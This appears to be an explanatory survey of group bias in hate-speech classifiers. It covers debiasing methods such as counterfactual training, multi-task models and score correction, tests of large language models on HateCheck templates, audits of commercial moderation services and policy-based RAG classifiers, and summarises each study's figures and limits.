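Token-level hate-sense disambiguation (THSD) assigns each word a sense from its context. It compares the word's vector with the vectors for the names of the labels, picks the closest label and adds that label's vector to the word's own. So "gay" can get a harmless sense in "I am a gay man" and a hateful one in an insult. Training doesn't need labels for individual words. It requires the most common sense in a post to match the post's label, and discourages mixtures of senses.

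| Accuracy on posts about | BERT | THSD |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| gay men | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| gay people | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Muslims | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| women | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| disabled people | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hispanic people | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| all test posts | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The groups with the lowest accuracy gained most. On HateXplain, a second dataset, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.75 for African targets and from 0.57 to 0.79 for Jewish ones. On both datasets, overall accuracy fell by one point and the spread between groups shrank by about 30%. Shah and colleagues call this spread the variance, but the figures for the first dataset match the standard deviation.

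Some of these gains may be unstable, because a group needed only 25 test posts to be included, and at that size one classification changes accuracy by four points. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a gain came from fewer false alarms or fewer missed hateful posts. In Chen and colleagues' test on groups absent from the training data, THSD missed most toxic comments.

### Training on counterfactual posts

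A counterfactual post is a copy of a training post with one thing changed. If the change is the group and the label stays the same, the group alone no longer predicts the label in that pair. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, produced such copies of 2,649 Dutch posts in four ways:

- A large language model chose a replacement group freely.
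- The model chose from a list of 85 Dutch group terms.
- A program tried every term on the list and kept those that GPT-2 considered at least as likely as the original. In "all Moroccans should go back to their country", "Turks" would pass this test more easily than "Germans".
- A program swapped terms within a category, such as gender, and matched nouns with nouns and adjectives with adjectives.

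All four made mistakes. The language model with the list changed the Dutch expression "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit them) into "to make someone white", which makes no sense.

Bauer and colleagues then trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set and tested it on short templates such as "hug [term]" and "destroy [term]". The middle columns show how often the model's classification changed when only the group term did. The last column shows the gap in error rates between groups.

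| Training copies | Accuracy | Verdict changed, toxic templates | Verdict changed, harmless templates | Equalised-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 11% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice | 79% | 26% | 1.1% | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 77% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 likelihood | 79% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.11 |
| Swaps within a category | 79% | 28% | 0.3% | 0.36 |

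The detector's classifications almost stopped depending on the target group for harmless templates, but for toxic templates they depended on it two to three times as often as before. Bauer and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect that unrealistic sentences introduced new biases.

A general drop in flagging may partly explain this result. BERTje correctly classified about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, but a larger share of acceptable ones. If scores fell overall, harmless templates would score well below the threshold for every group, but toxic ones would score close to it, where a small difference between groups can change the classification. The classifier would then wrongly remove fewer posts, but how well it protected people would vary more between groups.

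A counterfactual can also change the hateful part of a post instead of the group, for example by turning "I hate Muslims" into "I admire Muslims" and changing the label to "not hateful". *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that models trained on such edits wrongly flagged harmless uses of identity terms more often than models trained on the original posts. Mixing in other kinds of edits reduced these errors.

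### Giving the classifier information about the target

Adversarial training penalises an encoder for representing the target. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, rewarded it instead. Their recurrent network predicts both the toxicity of a comment and which of nine groups it mentions, using the same hidden layers. They expected this to help the model separate the mention of a group from the attack on it. The training loss is

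loss = Σ β · (0.6 · toxicity loss + 0.4 · identity losses)

The weight β is 3 for harmless comments that mention a group and 1 for all others.

On Jigsaw's news comments, F1 was 0.71, compared with 0.66 for the best ordinary network. BPSN AUC, which reflects false positives for each group, improved by about 5% to 7% for comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people. The model apparently became fairer while learning more about the target, whereas removal methods aim to make it fairer by taking that information out.

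The triple weight could explain much of this, since it penalises false alarms on comments about groups more heavily. Vaidya and colleagues also trained a version that predicted kinds of toxicity instead of groups, such as threats and insults, and it did no better than ordinary networks. If that version also used the triple weight, learning the groups probably helped. Schäfer and colleagues' experiment with BERT offers little support for that, though, since neither teaching the model the target nor hiding it made much difference to detection.

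In *Same Same, But Different*, Gupta, Lee and colleagues (2023) use a classifier with a shared layer followed by separate branches for comments about men and comments about women. They argue that a detector should recognise demeaning terms used only against one group, and that adversarial training discourages this.

In a network with a separate branch for each target group, the usual labels cause a problem that Gupta and colleagues call label contamination. "I hate men" is labelled toxic in the branch for men but non-toxic in the branch for women, so the second branch learns to treat "I hate" as non-toxic. Their method, CondMTL, trains each branch only on comments about its own group.

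| Model | Toxic comments about men caught | Toxic comments about women caught |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each group | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| Shared model, usual labels | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| CondMTL | 28.7% | 31.2% |

CondMTL solves the labelling problem. It caught more toxic comments than separate models did, but it also flagged 4% to 5% of harmless ones instead of about 3%, and the gap between men and women grew from 0.2 to 2.5 points. All the models were about 86% accurate, roughly the same as a program that flags nothing. CondMTL also needs the target of each new comment as input, whereas Vaidya and colleagues' network needs identity labels only during training.

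### Subtracting a measured bias

If the target is known, a developer can leave the classifier alone and correct its score. Jin and colleagues did this by subtracting each detector's average bias towards a group. Subtracting 0.13 from every score for posts about Muslims has the same effect as raising the threshold for those posts from 0.5 to 0.63. The correction therefore shifts the balance between false alarms and missed hate for each group, but it doesn't improve the detector's ranking of posts within a group.

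With HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, the share of hate caught rose from 61% to 73% for disabled people and from 59% to 65% for women, but fell from 86% to 79% for Black people. Average F1 rose only from 0.79 to 0.80, so the main effect was to spread the errors more evenly across groups.

The correction did almost nothing for the model that Zhou and colleagues had released, although that model had the most bias to subtract. It was one of the detectors whose scores were mostly close to 0 or 1. If a harmless post about Black people scores 0.98, subtracting 0.34 leaves 0.64, and the detector still flags it.

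## Large language models as hate-speech classifiers

A platform can moderate posts with a large language model without training a classifier. It sends the model instructions with each post, and the model returns a written verdict, often with a reason. The system no longer learns from Jigsaw's labels that "gay" predicts toxicity, but the model was trained on huge amounts of web text, which contains its own biases. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes such models as oversensitive to mentions of minorities and less sensitive to indirect attacks on majority groups.

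Platforms are relying more on this kind of moderation as older tools such as Perspective close. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2026) argue that accountability must keep pace. In *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, Vergani (2026) summarises a review of 56 detection studies published between 2017 and 2025. More than half used language models or related networks such as BERT, but only 36% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

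### The HateCheck test suite

A fair comparison between groups needs the same sentences about each group. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built such a test, *HateCheck*, after interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate. It has 29 parts, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with non-hateful sentences that resemble them. For example, one part contains threats, and another contains sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

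Most of the sentences come from templates such as "I hate [group]", which the researchers filled with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

BERT trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets classified only 35% of the template sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. Perspective classified about 80% correctly for every group, but it misjudged 84% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it. A classifier can therefore be about equally accurate across groups and still have a serious weakness that affects them all.

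Röttger and colleagues warn that a good HateCheck result shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The suite has also been public for six years, so the training data of recent language models may include it.

### The same sentence about seven groups

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song ran HateCheck on four language models in September 2026. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a short reason, and did not define hate speech. To compare groups, they used the 421 templates that are identical for all seven target groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not.

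Their measure is a group's excess error:

Δ(g) = average over templates t of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t for group g, and 0 otherwise. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but detects the versions about the other six groups, the template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the version about Muslims, the template adds 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds 0, because the sentence is equally hard for every group. Wang and Song calculate the measure separately for hateful templates, where it shows excess misses, and non-hateful ones, where it shows excess false alarms.

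Balanced accuracy here gives hateful and non-hateful sentences equal weight. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women | Excess misses for women, with a definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 6.7 |
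| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | – |

All four models would pass an ordinary accuracy check, and MiniMax, the least accurate, performed most evenly across the groups. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9.8%. The published figures imply that it missed roughly 17 hateful sentences about immigrants and only roughly 13 about the other five groups combined. Some of the missed sentences were blunt, such as "Women are just so sickening."

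Wang and Song conclude that the problem is structural because the old BERT models had a similar gap. That seems too strong, since Perspective had no such gap in 2020 and MiniMax's is small enough to be due to chance. Developers can apparently avoid the gap.

By contrast, the gaps in false alarms came mostly from reclaimed slurs, although GLM still had 3.6 points more false alarms for Black people when the wording was the same. Errors on reclaimed slurs matter to people who use these words about themselves, but some tests cannot detect such errors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

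### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song also compared the reasons a model gave for different versions of the same template. Hy4 produced this pair:

| Sentence | Verdict | Part of the stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I really can't stand women like you." | not hateful | "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender" |
| "I really can't stand trans people like you." | hateful | "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group" |

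The same contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women but caught other versions. Its stated reason for the miss was that the sentence was personal or did not target a group, while its reason for at least one other version included the group's protected status. The contrast also appeared in 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

The reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model may have generated "not hateful" first and then a reason to fit it, and almost any justification for that label has to deny an attack on a group. The models' other errors also cast doubt on the stated reasons. All four models flagged sentences such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although HateCheck counts that sentence as non-hateful because it attacks no protected group. An attack on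 an individual was therefore often enough for a verdict of hate speech, yet the models gave the same feature as their reason for labeling sentences about women "not hateful".

Ordinary usage may explain part of the gap. People normally use "woman" to refer to an individual, while "trans person" draws attention to the group. "I really am just going to murder that woman" could easily be about one particular woman, so some of the misses are understandable even though HateCheck labels the sentence hateful. This ambiguity doesn't explain the misses on sentences about women in general.

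### Adding a definition to the prompt

If the models didn't know that hate speech includes attacks based on sex, a definition should help. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics, and reran the seven-group templates. The gap for women shrank by 1.5 points for Hy4 and 1.8 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition did not close the gap, though it may have narrowed it somewhat, since the data are compatible with a drop of about four points for either model.

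The definition also did some harm, because it mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and it missed 13 sentences it had caught before, on the grounds that the definition does not list immigrants. Omitting a group from the definition had a clearer effect than including one.

Confidence scores don't make these errors easy to catch either. The models' average confidence in their wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups, and MiniMax had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. A platform that sent only less confident verdicts to human moderators would miss those errors.

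### Other models and real comments

All four models come from Chinese providers, and the test sentences are short and artificial. *Rating the Raters*, by Pratik Sachdeva and Nathan Boudol, covers a wider range, with nine models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's ten questions about 5,990 real comments. Each comment had a single target on which at least 75% of the human annotators had agreed.

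For every question, Sachdeva and Boudol modelled the odds that a model picks the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, such as "strongly agree" over "agree":

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ − β

Here θ is how hateful the comment is according to human ratings, δ is how extreme a comment must be to score highly on the question, α is the model's general threshold, and τ is the step between the two answers. β is the extra threshold the model applies to comments about a particular group. A β of 0.2 for gay people divides the odds of the more hateful answer by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 for comments that target them.

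Across nine models and 14 groups, 82 of the 126 values of β were significantly different from zero. Chance would produce about 13 even at the loosest significance level in the paper. Every model had a lower threshold for comments targeting Muslims, so it rated them as hateful more readily than their human scores would predict. Most models had a higher threshold for comments targeting gay people, roughly the opposite of what Jigsaw found in 2017. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower thresholds.

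These results depend on the human ratings. If people underrated hate against Muslims, an unbiased model would appear to flag it too often. With thousands of comments, even small differences become statistically significant. But the direction of the bias varies by group and, for Black people, by model, so the models clearly do not share one bias that a single correction could remove.

### Commercial moderation services

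Many sites buy a ready-made service instead of writing their own prompts. Hartmann and colleagues tested five such services between March and August 2024. Only Amazon disclosed its model type, which was based on BERT, so the results show how much of the earlier bias remained in commercial products rather than in prompted language models specifically.

The researchers balanced each dataset so that half the posts were hateful. The table gives the results for Civil Comments, where the hate is mostly explicit, and for the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), where much of it is implicit.

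| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, hateful missed | SBIC, harmless flagged | SBIC, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective scores well on Civil Comments partly because Jigsaw published that dataset. The averages also hide large differences between groups. In the machine-generated ToxiGen data, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 examples about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

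To isolate the effect of the identity term, Hartmann and colleagues replaced 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups and compared the scores. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54, past a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased. Terms for Latinx people mostly lowered the score, which fits the researchers' finding that hate against this group often goes undetected.

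Hartmann and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that hides words in a post and estimates how much each contributes to the score. For OpenAI's service, "gay", "muslim" and "christians" were among the words that contributed most to false alarms on ToxiGen, while "lucky" and "health" contributed most to missed hate. In a sample of errors that the researchers read, neutral statements containing an identity term made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false alarms, and 8% to 15% of the misses referred to a group by a paraphrase or an unfamiliar name.

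The training data could explain this pattern. In HateXplain, one of the audit's four datasets, 85% of the sentences with one of the chosen identity terms were labeled hate speech. A service trained on similar data would learn the same shortcut as Jigsaw's early model and would have little basis for a decision without the terms. But the audit could not establish the cause, because the companies do not give access to the models' weights or training data. Even estimating which words affected the classifications took more than a million queries.

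### Editing the list of protected groups

A language model can also classify posts using a written policy that the platform edits. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe such a system from their company, Contextual AI. For each post, the system searches a hate-speech policy for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which decides whether the post breaks the rules. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a platform protect a new group by adding the group's name to the policy, without retraining the model.

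The researchers added Trump voters, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people, and wrote 460 HateCheck-style sentences about each. F1 was 0.972 on these sentences, compared with 0.988 on the original HateCheck. Perspective's "identity attack" score had an F1 of only 0.143, but this is weak evidence of its quality because Perspective had no instruction to treat these groups as protected.

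They then removed one group at a time from the policy. Attacks on that group should now be allowed, and the verdicts on the other two should stay the same.

| Group removed | Sentences about that group correctly allowed | Hate against Trump voters caught | Harmless sentences about Trump voters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 94.1% | 15.1% |
| Trump voters | 97.2% | – | – |
| furries | 99.1% | 86.4% | 24.5% |
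| homeless people | 98.5% | 85.0% | 15.1% |

The system followed the edits well for the group that had been on the list, but removing furries made it worse in both directions at judging sentences about Trump voters. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping terms in the policy text caused this. Even before any removal, the system flagged 15% of the harmless sentences about Trump voters but only 3% of those about homeless people.

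Editing the list therefore controls which groups the policy covers, but not how equally it covers them. A detailed policy with examples might narrow the gap for women more than Wang and Song's short definition did. Willats and colleagues don't report HateCheck results by group, so we don't know whether it would.

The approach is close to the opposite of removing target-group information, because a model must distinguish posts about homeless people from posts about furries to apply a rule that protects the first group but not the second.

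Another prompt-only method has the model answer as a member of the target group. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried this with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1,200 ToxiGen statements. For instance, a model judging hate against Muslims answered once as a Muslim and once as a Catholic. Models using target-group personas were more accurate in every comparison and missed less hate, but in nearly all cases they also flagged more harmless statements. The method would therefore worsen the original problem with Perspective. Like GetFair, it also requires someone to identify each post's target first.

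### Which removal methods still apply

Removing target-group information requires access to the vectors a model computes from text. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can read and change its hidden states. Customers of a closed model often receive only text, although some providers also return embeddings. This allowed Saillenfest to use nonlinear erasure to remove information about religion from GPT-4 embeddings of Jigsaw comments.

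| What the platform can obtain | Methods it can use |
|---|---|
| Weights and hidden states | Adversarial training, projection, nonlinear erasure, filters |
| Embeddings | Projection, nonlinear erasure and filters, followed by the platform's own classifier |
| Scores | Subtracting a measured bias, separate thresholds |
| Text only | Masking or swapping identity terms, changing the prompt or policy |

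The simplest way to use an open-weight model is as an encoder only. The platform takes a hidden state, removes the target information and trains a small classifier on the result, just as with BERT. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) shows that hidden states contain enough information for detection. It breaks the hidden states of two Qwen3 models into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and selects those most active in toxic text. These features alone identified English toxicity with an F1 above 0.90. Such classifiers still need debiasing because they inherit the language model's biases and can have unequal error rates across groups, as *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns.

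Target-group information is harder to remove when the language model itself generates the label. A BERT classifier uses one vector per post, but a language model's later layers combine the vectors of many tokens. If someone erases the group from the last token's vector at one layer, the next layer can recover it from the vector for "Muslim" or "mosque". The erasure would have to cover every relevant token, probably at several layers. A linear method such as LEACE would not be enough, because the following layers are nonlinear.

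No 2026 study seems to have tested removing target-group information inside a language model that classifies hate speech. Simai et al. and Saillenfest erased information from embeddings and trained separate classifiers on them. The closest precedent inside a working model is *SteerRM* (2026), which deals with reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. It compares answers that differ only in formatting, finds the features that respond to the difference and suppresses them without retraining. The same steps could be applied to pairs of posts that differ only in the group they mention, which HateCheck's templates would supply.

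To close the gap that Wang and Song found, the erasure would have to hide which group a post mentions but keep the fact that it mentions one, as Schäfer and colleagues tried to do with BERT. The classifier would then give "women like you" and "trans people like you" the same verdict, though not necessarily the right one. Reclaimed slurs would probably become harder to judge, because recognising a friendly use requires knowing which group the slur refers to, and often whether the writer belongs to it.
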